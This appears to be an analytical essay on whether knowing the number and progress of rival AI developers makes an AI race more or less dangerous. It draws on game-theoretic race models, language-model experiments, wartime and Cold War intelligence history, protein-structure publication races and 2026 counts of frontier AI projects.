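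It isn't clear that these models followed the race correctly. Pham and colleagues tested a different small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules and the state of play. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payment for a single round. But it correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time, updated it after a move 22% of the time, and calculated expected payoffs 17% of the time. A model like this could choose Safe or Unsafe in every round without correctly working out who was ahead. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano may do better, but they didn't take this test.

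A language model can also match people's average behaviour for different reasons. In the first five rounds of two-player races, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's choices. The rival's previous move accounted for 48% of what the statistical model relied on for people, but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Across seven language models, the average rate of choosing Unsafe ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for one of Google's Gemini models. We therefore shouldn't take a language model's response to an extra rival as a guide to how people, let alone companies, would respond.

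### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments both varies what players know about the number of rivals and lets them choose how safe to be, and no other published experiment appears to do so.

| Experiment | Number of rivals | Do players know it? | Safety choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosey and colleagues, random participation | Varies | No | No |
| Boosey and colleagues, chosen entry | Varies | In half the groups | No |
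| Garcia and Tor, quiz | Believed number varies | Told 10 or 100 | No |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | Always one | Yes | Yes |
| Pham and colleagues, language models | One to four | Yes | Yes |

An experiment could fill this gap by having people play the race game in groups of two and five. Some groups would be told their size, and others only that the two sizes were equally likely. Comparing informed groups of different sizes would show the effect of having more known rivals, and comparing them with uninformed groups of the same size would show the effect of knowing the group size.

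Privately telling just one player the number of players would also be useful, because that player would respond only to the number of rivals. When everyone learns that there are five players, each also responds to how they expect the others to react. These two effects were about equally large in the earlier example from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model.

Such an experiment should also let players set their spending and their precautions separately. In the race game, a player can speed up only by becoming less safe, so an experimenter can't see whether news of more rivals makes someone both spend less and take fewer precautions. Real developers make these decisions separately, and theory gives reasons to expect that combination. The setback would also need to hurt everyone, since players who risk only their own winnings may be more or less careful than players who put everyone's winnings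 at risk.

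## Does it matter more to know how far along the rivals are?

A developer with five rivals may be level with all of them or a year ahead. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, once every team knows every capability, the number of teams matters only because it affects how far ahead the leader is. But the model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins and that teams choose their safety level only once. Later models each drop one of these assumptions, and their results differ on whether knowing how far along their rivals are makes developers safer.

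### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the original model. Two states compete to build a dangerous technology. As before, a state's performance is its capability minus its safety level, $k = x - s$. State $i$ beats state $j$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i}+e^{mk_j}},$$

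where $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. If $m=0$, the winner is a coin toss. A state whose performance is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time if $m=2$, 65% if $m=6$ and 99% if $m=50$. As $m$ grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in the original model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the new technology improves on an existing one, and less decisive when developers have to search through a wide range of ideas. By that standard, a race to build larger versions of today's AI models would be fairly decisive, while a race among projects that are each trying something new would depend more on luck.

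The paper compares the same three cases as the original model, in which the states know neither capability, only their own, or both. Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because a state gains more by cutting precautions when small differences decide the winner. A race is always at least as safe when the states know neither capability as when each knows only its own. A state that knows neither has an even chance of being ahead, so it is reluctant to take risks, whereas one that learns it is weak has more reason to take them.

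Letting the states see each other's capability as well can raise or lower the risk. If they are far apart, they compete less, but if they are close, each cuts its precautions to get ahead. With $\mu=1.44$ and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when $m$ is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. In a less decisive race, two well-matched states gain little from cutting precautions, so learning that they are close does less harm. A weak state that can't see its rival still takes risks, in case the rival is weak too.

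Making capabilities public doesn't always raise the risk much, even in a perfectly decisive race. At these settings, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of 49.5% whether capabilities are public or private. But in the earlier example of two teams with $\mu=4$ and an enmity of 0.5, making capabilities public more than doubled the risk.

Emery-Xu and colleagues remark that safety falls as the number of states rises, but they don't test this, because their model always has two states. In their model, the loser can also endanger everyone, for instance through risky tests. If both states' precautions count equally and enmity is 1, the formula for states that know neither side's capability gives half the original safety level. A state's precaution then removes only half as much danger if that state wins, but slows that state down just as much.

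### Five rivals, all a year behind

Suppose taking every precaution delays a developer by a year, so that one unit of performance is a year's work. The developer has five rivals and has been treating them all as level with itself. Everyone then learns that all five are a year behind. How does that news compare with learning that there are ten rivals instead of five?

We can extend the model to more developers by making each one's chance of winning proportional to $e^{mk}$. Suppose enmity is 1, so a developer gains nothing if a rival wins, and let $P$ be its chance of winning. A tiny cut of $\varepsilon$ in its safety level raises its chance of winning by $mP(1-P)\varepsilon$. Balancing the gain from the cut against its cost, as in the original model, gives

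$$s = \frac{1}{m(1-P)},$$

up to a maximum of 1. The risks of disaster below follow from this extension and are not Emery-Xu and colleagues' findings. With $m=2$, a developer whose performance is six months ahead of a single rival's wins 73% of the time, and with $m=6$ it wins 95% of the time.

| Rivals | $m=2$, all level | $m=2$, all a year behind | $m=6$, all level | $m=6$, all a year behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
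| 1 | 0% | 8% | 67% | 19% |
| 5 | 40% | 30% | 80% | 42% |
| 10 | 45% | 40% | 82% | 50% |

In the more decisive race, learning that all five rivals are a year behind cuts the risk from 80% to 42%. Learning that there are ten rivals level with the developer, instead of five, raises the risk by only 2 percentage points. The developer's safety level rises from 0.20 to 0.71 when everyone learns about its lead. If only the developer knew, and its rivals kept acting as if they were level, it would choose 0.73. Almost all of the change is therefore a direct response to the lead, whereas in the earlier example about the number of teams, roughly half of the change depended on others finding out too.

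The number of rivals still matters once the developer knows its lead, because each rival has its own chance of getting lucky. With $m=6$, the risk is 19% if one rival is a year behind and 50% if ten are. The number would stop mattering only in a perfectly decisive race, where the risk would be zero if every rival were a year behind and 100% if even one were level.

The lead matters less in the less decisive race. Learning about it lowers the risk from 40% to 30%, while the difference in risk between having one equally advanced rival and having five is 40 percentage points. A lead over a single rival even makes this race slightly more dangerous, because the rival cuts its precautions to catch up.

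A developer that doesn't know its rivals' methods is probably closer to this less decisive case. It may know from tests of released models that five companies are a year behind, but it can't tell from those tests whether one of them has a different technical approach that will soon put it ahead of everyone. A developer that knows less about methods can rely less on a measured lead and has more reason to care how many other projects are trying.

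A lead may also fail to restrain the rivals who are behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that a lagging state waits until it catches up before using a risky technology if the competitors are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable. But when enmity is high, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of the paper. So learning that its rivals are far behind could reassure a developer or alarm it, depending on whether those rivals can tolerate losing.

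### When firms can respond to each other

AI companies release one model after another, and they can change course when a rival does. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh's September 2026 paper, models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, advances at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, there is no risk. Above it, the firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both their profits, and this risk generally grows with the distance from the threshold.

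Pacing means slowing capability work so that safety work can keep up, here by advancing at speed $g$ along the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrinks at rate $\beta$ with its rival's, where $\alpha > \beta$. Whether the firms race or pace depends on how the risk compares with two cutoffs, $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$.

For an invented example, suppose a year of racing adds one unit of capability and the threshold advances by half a unit a year. Each unit raises a firm's own profit by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%. To keep things simple, let the yearly risk be the same at any distance above the threshold. The cutoffs are then 5% and 10% a year:

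| Yearly risk above the threshold | What the firms can sustain | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing | Both firms expect to earn more by racing together than by pacing together |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing | Both prefer pacing together, but neither wants to slow down if the other always races |
| Above 10% | Only pacing | A firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival keeps racing |

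The cutoffs come from the extra half unit of capability that a racing firm gains each year over a pacing one. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows 5 percentage points a year faster than if both paced, since the rival's extra progress cancels half the benefit. A firm whose rival races anyway gives up the full 10 points by pacing. Faster safety work lowers both cutoffs because it shrinks the capability advantage of racing over pacing. If the threshold advanced by 0.75 units a year, the cutoffs would be 2.5% and 5%.

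In the middle range, firms can sustain pacing by each promising to race if the other does, but only if they can see each other. A leader may also have to give up its lead. In the pacing equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh construct, a leader at the threshold can slow down while its rival races to catch up, and both then pace. If capabilities are already too far above the threshold, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety work to catch up.

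### Why a delay in seeing a rival makes pacing harder

Companies often have internal models that are more capable than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, and a rival sees the firm's progress only at deployment. A firm that secretly races gains $1-g$ units on a pacing rival for each year of the lag. The rival starts racing when it finds out, but it can't go faster than the cheating firm, so it never closes the gap. The cheating firm keeps the extra profit until a disaster ends the race.

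If both firms in the invented example discount future profits at 15% a year, pacing survives a lag of up to about one year when the yearly risk is 5.5%, about two years when it is 6%, and about eight years when it is 8%. A shorter lag therefore helps most when the risk is only just high enough to make both firms prefer pacing. It can't help when the risk is below 5%, and above 10% pacing can survive any lag.

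Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator could shorten the lag by working inside a company and tracking its internal models. They mention METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The benefit depends on the evaluator seeing the most advanced work and on rivals believing its reports.

Faster detection can occasionally make cooperation harder. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) finds this in a related model, where a firm that stops can't start again and disaster can strike only while the more advanced firm is still moving forward. If news of a stop travels very slowly, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because neither expects that stopping would make the other stop in time. But a firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop. With moderate trust between the firms, somewhat faster news can tempt each to wait for proof that the other has stopped,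 which removes the equilibrium in which both stop early. Once news travels fast enough, early stopping becomes possible again.

### What might a third firm change?

Neither paper solves its full model for three firms. But *Racing to Ruin* shows that when firms see every stop immediately, they won't push the technology past a certain limit, and Fudenberg and Koh explain in a footnote that the reasoning extends to more firms. The last firm still developing would choose to stop at the limit. The second-to-last firm knows this, so it can stop without being left behind, and the same applies to each earlier firm.

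The limit probably changes when more firms join. In one of the paper's examples, two firms share a prize according to their relative capability. If we add firms under the same rule, using one of the example's settings, the limit rises from 3.5 units of capability with two firms to 3.9 with three and 4.3 with six. The third firm makes the largest difference because once a firm has two rivals, most of the prize is already available to win from them.

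We can only conjecture how a third firm would affect incentives in the pacing model. Suppose one joins the invented example, and each unit of capability that either rival gains lowers a firm's profit by 10%. If all three race, each firm's profit rises 20% per unit from its own progress and falls 20% from its rivals' progress. Racing together then gains them nothing, so the lower cutoff falls from 5% to zero and all three prefer pacing at any level of risk. If each rival's unit instead lowers profit by only 5%, the two rivals together do as much harm as the single rival did before, and the cutoff stays at 5%. A third firm could therefore leave the incentive to pace unchanged or even strengthen it.

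Trust and monitoring seem more likely to suffer. The more rivals a developer has, the less sure it can be that all of them will honour an agreement. Monitors' mistakes could also add up. If a monitor has a 5% chance each year of wrongly accusing any given firm of racing, and one accusation ends the agreement, the agreement has a 10% chance of ending this way each year with two firms and a 26% chance with six. The firms could reduce this danger by checking accusations before responding, but they would then respond more slowly to real breaches.

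Two firms that can see each other's progress perfectly might keep pace with each other while a third firm, unknown to both, overtakes them. Monitoring progress therefore doesn't remove the need to count projects, since an evaluator can't report on a laboratory that nobody has asked it to visit.

### Should developers reveal how far along they are?

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states are at least as safe when they know no capabilities as when each knows its own. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can restrain each other more easily when they see each other's progress. The results differ on whether secrecy about capability helps because the players in the two models use information differently. In the first model, each state chooses only once and can't respond to what it later sees, so information can only change how tempting it is to cut precautions at the start. In the second, the race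 continues, so a firm tempted to break an agreement has to consider what its rival will do on finding out.

The continuing race seems to describe AI companies better for now, because they release models often and have time to respond to each other. It would fit less well if a company believed that its next training run would decide the race. A rival's threat to race afterwards would then mean little, and evidence that the two companies were level could lead both to cut their precautions.

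Companies may be able to get some of the benefit of monitoring without publishing everyone's position. To enforce a pacing agreement, a company needs to know whether its rivals are keeping to the agreed speed, but not necessarily which of them is ahead or by how much. An evaluator could report only whether each company had broken the agreement. The leader would then be less likely to learn that a rival was close behind, although companies could still infer something about their rivals' progress from the models those rivals released.

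Bostrom also argues that openness about capability helps people outside the race. Governments and the public could see what was coming and prepare for it, and better forecasts of the risks could attract more investment in safety when the world most needed it. He thinks openness would also make it easier for a government to take over a leading project, since officials could see when and where to step in. Whether a takeover would be an improvement depends on the government. He acknowledges that in Armstrong and colleagues' model, openness about capability makes the race more dangerous on average.

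Bostrom points out, however, that developers might disclose their capabilities only to chosen audiences. He also raises the possibility of a trusted neutral party that monitors progress at several organisations. A government could prepare using a confidential report that rivals never saw. Such a report would avoid telling close competitors that they were close, but it also wouldn't reassure a developer that wrongly believed it was behind.

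Test results help rivals catch up much less than published methods do. But test results still show what is achievable, and a surprisingly good one could lead rivals to invest more money in the race.

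## What happened in past races when rivals were counted but not understood?

During the Second World War, American and British scientists feared that Germany was building an atomic bomb. Between 1957 and 1961, American officials tried to estimate how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. Biologists still race to publish the shapes of proteins, usually without knowing who else is working on the same protein. In each case the competitors mostly worried about a single rival, so past races are better evidence about the effect of a first rival than of a fifth.

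### The fear of a German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. Scientists who had fled to Britain and the United States therefore had good reason to suspect a German bomb project, though they knew very little about what German scientists were doing. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt of the danger.

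Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, worked on the atomic bomb in Britain and then at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed it. In a 1985 article that *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005) quotes, he recalled persuading himself that only an Allied bomb could stop Germany from using one. He never meant the Allies to drop theirs. For him, one German project justified the work. A second hostile project would have raised the chance that somebody succeeded early but added little to his reason for building a bomb, because the same bomb could have deterred both.

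By 1944 Rotblat could see how long the work was taking. *Rotblat Account* gives his reasoning that if the Americans needed so much time, his fear that Germany would be first was groundless. But his project's slow progress was evidence only about the methods he knew, and Germany might find a different one. In an interview quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he couldn't be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut, so he kept working.

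Fear of a German bomb explains why many scientists joined the Manhattan Project better than it explains the project's pace. The United States built several kinds of plant for making bomb material at the same time instead of waiting to see which worked best, an expensive choice that makes most sense for a country in a hurry. But the country was at war and would have wanted a powerful weapon quickly even if Germany had no bomb project, so it is hard to say how much the fear sped up the work.

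### What happened when the rival disappeared?

The Alsos mission, an Allied intelligence team, followed the advancing armies into Europe to find out what German scientists had achieved. In Strasbourg in November 1944, it captured papers showing that Germany was far from having a bomb. In 1942, Germany had decided against a full-scale attempt to build one, and its scientists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction.

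Rotblat learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up on building an atomic bomb. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

The Manhattan Project did not slow down after Germany surrendered. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that its staff had never worked harder to speed things up than they did then. They tested a bomb in July 1945, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

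Rotblat asked why the other scientists had stayed, since Germany had been the main motive for many of them. The most common reason they gave was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought a bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed the project should have stopped but were afraid that leaving would harm their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

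News that Germany had no bomb gave General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, no reason to stop, because he already saw the Soviet Union as a rival. Rotblat remembered him saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

The news also came late. By the end of 1944, the United States had already paid for most of the factories it needed, so stopping would have saved much less than in 1942. This resembles Loury's patent race, in which firms commit their budgets at the start, so learning later that a rival has gone can't change what they have already spent.

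Rotblat's departure might have led colleagues to reconsider, but the intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to discuss his reason for leaving. Officially, he left because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

Belief in a single rival was therefore enough to draw people into the project, but only one of them left on principle after they stopped believing in it. The war with Japan would have kept the project going anyway, so this case doesn't show that removing a rival never slows a race.

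### Counting Soviet missiles

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. Many Americans came to fear a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would have far more ICBMs than the United States. American officials knew they had only one rival, but they misjudged how far along it was.

The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list the forecasts that American agencies had made the year before:

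| Agency | Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961 | Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

In September 1961 the US intelligence agencies made a "sharp downward revision" to their joint estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers, to between 10 and 25 (State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). The CIA's earlier forecast had been too high by a factor of at least six, and even the lowest forecast by a factor of at least two. Later evidence suggests that the Soviet Union had only a handful.

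The same new information, much of it from the first American spy satellites, strongly supported the existing estimate of Soviet medium-range missiles, so American analysts were not overestimating everything the Soviets built.

An annex to a June 1961 estimate (CIA, 1961) helps explain the mistake. Analysts could count bombers using good information about production and the units that flew them. For missiles they relied much more on indirect evidence and on what they knew of Soviet military thinking, so their estimate of how many missiles the Soviet Union had depended partly on how many they thought it would want. The Air Force had the highest forecast and would operate the new American ICBMs, so its interests may have influenced its judgment.

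President Eisenhower's government expanded and accelerated its missile programmes after Sputnik. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and in March 1961 he asked Congress for more missile submarines and for the capacity to build Minuteman ICBMs twice as fast. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had already told reporters that he saw no gap, so belief in the gap can't fully explain Kennedy's request. Military leaders also wanted missiles that could survive a surprise attack better than bombers, and Kennedy had promised voters a stronger defence.

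Correcting the estimate did not end the build-up either. The United States had learned that it was well ahead of its only serious rival, but it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The correction may have had some effect, since the Air Force wanted a larger force and might have got it if the 1960 forecasts had been right. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, learning that it is well ahead can make a developer more cautious, but here that knowledge seems to have made little difference.

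Knowing how many missiles a rival has today doesn't reveal how many it will build. In March 1963 American intelligence had no evidence that the Soviet Union was trying to match American numbers, although it thought Soviet leaders were far from willing to accept inferiority, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963). By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. American analysts struggled for most of the 1960s to measure and understand this growth, as the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* recounts. The American build-up probably contributed to the Soviet one. If so, the 1960 overestimate of Soviet missiles helped create the competitor that American analysts had described.

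### Thousands of races to publish

Each of those cases happened only once, so we can't compare it with an otherwise similar case that had no rival. Scientific races are much more common. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, study structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A biologist grows crystals of a protein, fires X-rays at them and fits a model of the protein to the results. Taking longer usually produces better crystals and a better model, but the first team to publish gets more of the credit.

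Their theoretical model has two scientists, neither of whom can see whether the other has started or how far the other has got. Let $g$ be the probability that the other is working on the same protein. If so, the other is equally likely to have started at any time up to $\Delta$ years before or after. The first to finish gets a share $a$ of the project's value, and the second gets a smaller share $b$. If $Q(m)$ is the quality reached after working for $m$ years, these assumptions imply that each scientist stops when

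$$\frac{Q'(m)}{Q(m)} = r + \frac{g}{2\Delta}\times\frac{a-b}{a-\frac{g}{2}(a-b)}.$$

The left side is the rate at which quality is still improving, and $r$ is the rate at which the scientist discounts future rewards. The last term is what the scientist stands to lose by waiting when there might be a rival. It is zero if there is certainly no rival. As a rival becomes more likely, the term grows, so scientists stop earlier and produce worse work.

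To test this, Hill and Stein use the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where journals require biologists to deposit their results. Their main sample contains 20,434 protein structures, each the first of its kind. They measure quality by combining how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model fits data that the scientist set aside as a check, and how many parts of the protein bend at unlikely angles. Scientists can't easily exaggerate these scores, because the archive calculates or verifies them. They measure speed as the time from collecting the X-ray data to submitting the finished structure, which leaves out the time spent growing crystals.

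Hill and Stein count a race when two teams had both submitted structures of the same or a very similar protein before either structure became public. They measure a protein's potential by predicting how often its structure will be cited, using facts known in advance, such as which species the protein comes from and how many papers already discuss it. They find that races are about 60% more common at the 90th percentile of potential than at the 10th, though still rare, at roughly 10% compared with 6%.

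High-potential proteins could be harder to work on, which might also explain the lower quality of that work. Adjusting for the proteins' size hardly changes the results. A better check uses structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job was to map many proteins. These groups published only about a fifth of their structures and had much less reason to race. Their work was about as good as other teams' on low-potential proteins but clearly better on high-potential ones. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two kinds of team to competition.

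They also compared human proteins with those of other species, because medical uses make research on human proteins more competitive. In a survey experiment, they told some structural biologists that another team was very probably working on the same project, and told others that this was unlikely.

| Comparison | Difference in time | Difference in quality |
|---|---|---|
| High-potential proteins against low-potential ones | 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
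| The same, after subtracting the difference found in structural genomics groups | Over 4 months shorter | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Human proteins against others | About 2 months shorter | 0.2 standard deviations lower |
| Survey: rival likely against rival unlikely | 6 months shorter | Index of planned checks 3.4% lower |

The comparison with structural genomics groups gives the most believable estimate of the effect on finished work. The human-protein result is less convincing. Human proteins are only 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. If that difference alone lowered quality by 0.2 standard deviations, going from no chance of a race to certainty would lower it by about seven standard deviations, which is hard to believe. Either the archive misses most of the competition that scientists notice, or human proteins differ in some other way that affects quality.

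The survey varied only what people believed about a rival, so it isolates the effect of that belief better than the archive can. Respondents who thought a rival was likely planned to finish in 11 months instead of 17, but they planned to skip few of their checks. Plans to do even the most substantial checks, such as repeating the main experiment, fell by only 5% to 10%. People who fear a rival may therefore save time mostly by working harder or putting other projects aside. However, the question was hypothetical, only 309 of the roughly 3,000 biologists contacted answered it, and people may not like to admit they would cut corners. Scientists in nine other fields also said they would finish sooner if a rival were likely, and in most fields they planned fewer checks.

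Other biologists later closed about three-quarters of the gap in quality by solving the same protein structures again. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. A disaster caused by a rushed AI system might not be repairable.

### Did the scientists know how many rivals they had?

Structural biologists racing to solve the same protein structure mostly didn't know about their rivals, because the Protein Data Bank hides each structure until its release and researchers rarely share early results. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) describes such races, in which most of the losers learned of their rivals only near the end of their projects.

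Scientists could see that a protein was attractive to study. In the survey, they put the chance of a competing team at 72% if they expected to publish in a leading journal and 57% if they expected to publish in a middling one. They were estimating whether they had any rivals, not how many.

Hill and Stein found that proteins in the archive that were actually in a race were not measurably lower in quality than the rest. They point out that an actual race is a poor measure of how much competition a scientist expected, which may explain the result. Scientists who don't know they have a rival won't hurry because of one, and those who wrongly suspect a rival may rush a project that nobody else is working on.

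Structures from actual races took about five months less to finish, but part of that difference could come from how the sample was chosen. It includes only the first structure released for each protein, so a team that took longer might have lost its race and been left out.

The study provides very little evidence about the effect of a second or third rival. Its model has two scientists, its survey questions are about one other team, and only 5.6% of the races in the companion paper involved three or more teams. But it does show that believing they have one rival is enough to make people hurry, even when they know nothing about that rival's progress.

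Scientists also seem to expect too much competition. Structural biologists surveyed by Hill and Stein put the chance of being beaten to publication after submitting a paper at 27%. The actual rate in the archive was 3%, or 8% for projects most like the one in the survey question. They also expected a losing paper to get 59% fewer citations than the winner, when the real difference was about 21%. Some may have been thinking of looser kinds of overlap that the archive doesn't record, but that is unlikely to explain their pessimism about citations.

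The formula above shows how much the second mistake could matter. Suppose a scientist is sure of having a rival, and either could have started up to a year before the other. If the loser forfeits 21% of the credit, the rival adds about 12 percentage points a year to what the scientist expects to lose by waiting. If the scientist believes the loser forfeits 59%, the rival adds about 42. A scientist can therefore be right about the number of rivals and still rush too much by overestimating how much credit the loser forfeits.

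Teams that learned of a rival's success before finishing their own work took 1.4 years longer than teams that had already submitted their results. Many used the extra time to study more proteins or to explain what the protein does. This suggests that teams slow down once they have lost the race, but teams still working when a rival published were probably slower to begin with.

Hill and Stein suggest that better information about the real odds might ease scientists' worries, but they did not test whether it would slow anyone down. The survey gives some reason to think it could, since biologists who thought a rival was unlikely planned to spend six months longer on their work.

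## How many AI projects are there in 2026, and do developers act on the number?

Surveys of projects trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) found 45 in 2017 and 72 in 2020. In late 2026 the count could be anywhere from 4 to about 40, depending on how close a project must be to the leading ones to be included. When leading developers explain their safety decisions, they do mention rivals, but they mostly refer to their own lead or to how careful their rivals are, and rarely to the number of rivals.

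### Two surveys of AGI projects

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) searched for every active AGI project and found 45, most at universities or companies. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the search with extra sources, including a company database and a code-sharing site, and found 72.

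Nearly all of this apparent 60% growth in three years came from better searching. Fitzgerald and colleagues looked again for projects that had been active in 2017 and found 70. Thirteen of those had since stopped and 15 new ones had started, so the real increase was two. A developer that counted its rivals using the two surveys would have thought it had gained 27.

To count as active, a project needed some visible activity in the previous three years, such as a paper or a blog post. A project that had disbanded in 2019 therefore still counted in 2020. Projects didn't have to show progress, since their research might be private. Fitzgerald and colleagues kept a separate list of projects that claimed to focus on AGI but showed no other activity.

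The total also depended on a judgment about technical approaches. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, is the technique behind today's leading models. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that worked only on deep learning unless they said they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many to survey. OpenAI and Google's DeepMind met that condition and were two of the four largest projects counted. The other two were academic brain-research projects in Lausanne, and neither is among the developers of leading models in 2026. A developer that wants to count its serious rivals has to guess which approaches could work, and in 2020 that was hard even when projects described their methods openly.

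Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume in their model that capability is spread evenly among teams. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that most real projects were small to medium, with a few dozen staff at most, while the largest had over 100 times as many people as the smallest. Size is only a rough guide to capability, but if capability was similarly uneven, most of the 72 projects were too far behind to affect the leaders, and a few more small projects would not have affected them either.

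Most of the 72 projects showed no activity on AGI safety, and some openly dismissed the concern. This fits Bostrom's worry that a large pool of developers will include careless ones. OpenAI and DeepMind, which turned out to be near the front of the field, were among the projects that were active on safety.

### Counting the projects near the front

Nobody seems to have published a comparable survey since 2020, but public test results allow a rough count of the leaders. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* compared developers on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest of any public model, at 65. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, and OpenAI, Google and Meta were in between.

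Different criteria give very different totals:

| What a project needs in order to count | Who counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A public model that beats the best Chinese one | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta | 4 |
| A public model probably within a year of the front | Those four, Elon Musk's xAI, and the Chinese developers of Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek | At least 8 |
| A plan to build advanced AI, whatever its results so far | Those eight, Discovery Loop, and the young research companies that The Economist counted, probably including SSI | Up to about 40 |

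The last total may be too high, because some of The Economist's 29 companies may not be trying to build advanced AI. The smallest total also depends on which test is used. xAI might belong in the first row, since Tom's Hardware put "practically every" Western frontier developer above the Chinese ones but named only three besides Anthropic. Artificial Analysis had also recently changed how it calculates the index, which moved Chinese models slightly further down.

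### How many rivals does the leader effectively have?

A count treats all qualifying rivals as equal, but a developer presumably worries more about the closest ones. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that one Chinese model, GLM 5.3, is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. It also cites Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were three to six months behind the leading models. Many Chinese models are open-weight, and according to Tom's Hardware, the gap could grow to nine months as the United States tightens its controls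 on chips.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' race model, extended to more than two developers as in the earlier example, can turn these gaps into an effective number of rivals. If everyone takes the same precautions, a rival that is $t$ years behind the leader counts as $e^{-mt}$ of a rival that is level with it, where $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. Suppose the leader has four American rivals, each three months behind, and three Chinese ones, each seven months behind:

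| | $m=2$ | $m=6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Each American rival | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Each Chinese rival | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| All seven together | 3.4 | 1.0 |

In the more decisive race, seven rivals reduce the leader's chance of winning to 50%, as much as one rival level with the leader would. In the less decisive race, they reduce it to 23%, as much as 3.4 such rivals would.

The effect of a newcomer depends on where it starts. With $m=6$, another Chinese developer seven months behind would raise the leader's effective number by 3%, while a newcomer level with the leader would double it. The effective number also differs between developers. For one of the Chinese developers in this example, the seven others are equivalent to 65 rivals level with it, because five of them are ahead of it.

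Some rivals also keep up partly by following the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. They can train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and copy techniques that American companies have already shown to work.

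If that is right, a leader that slows down loses less ground than its lead suggests. If American companies held back new models for six months, for example, Chinese companies would have fewer models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects that limiting American companies' computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. That forecast is untested, and the effect would presumably be different for a rival like SSI, which may be using an entirely different method.

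### Projects that a count would miss

Baum's first survey missed at least 25 of the 70 projects that Fitzgerald and colleagues later dated to 2017. Some may have been impossible to find at the time, because a project founded in 2016 might not have a website until 2018. Both surveys used only public information, and the 2020 search was mainly in English, so Fitzgerald and colleagues describe their total as a lower bound.

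The 2020 survey identified military connections for only nine of the 72 projects, mostly funding for basic research, and found no large government project. But it relied on public documents, which are unlikely to reveal secret projects, and governments could have started a large project in the six years since.

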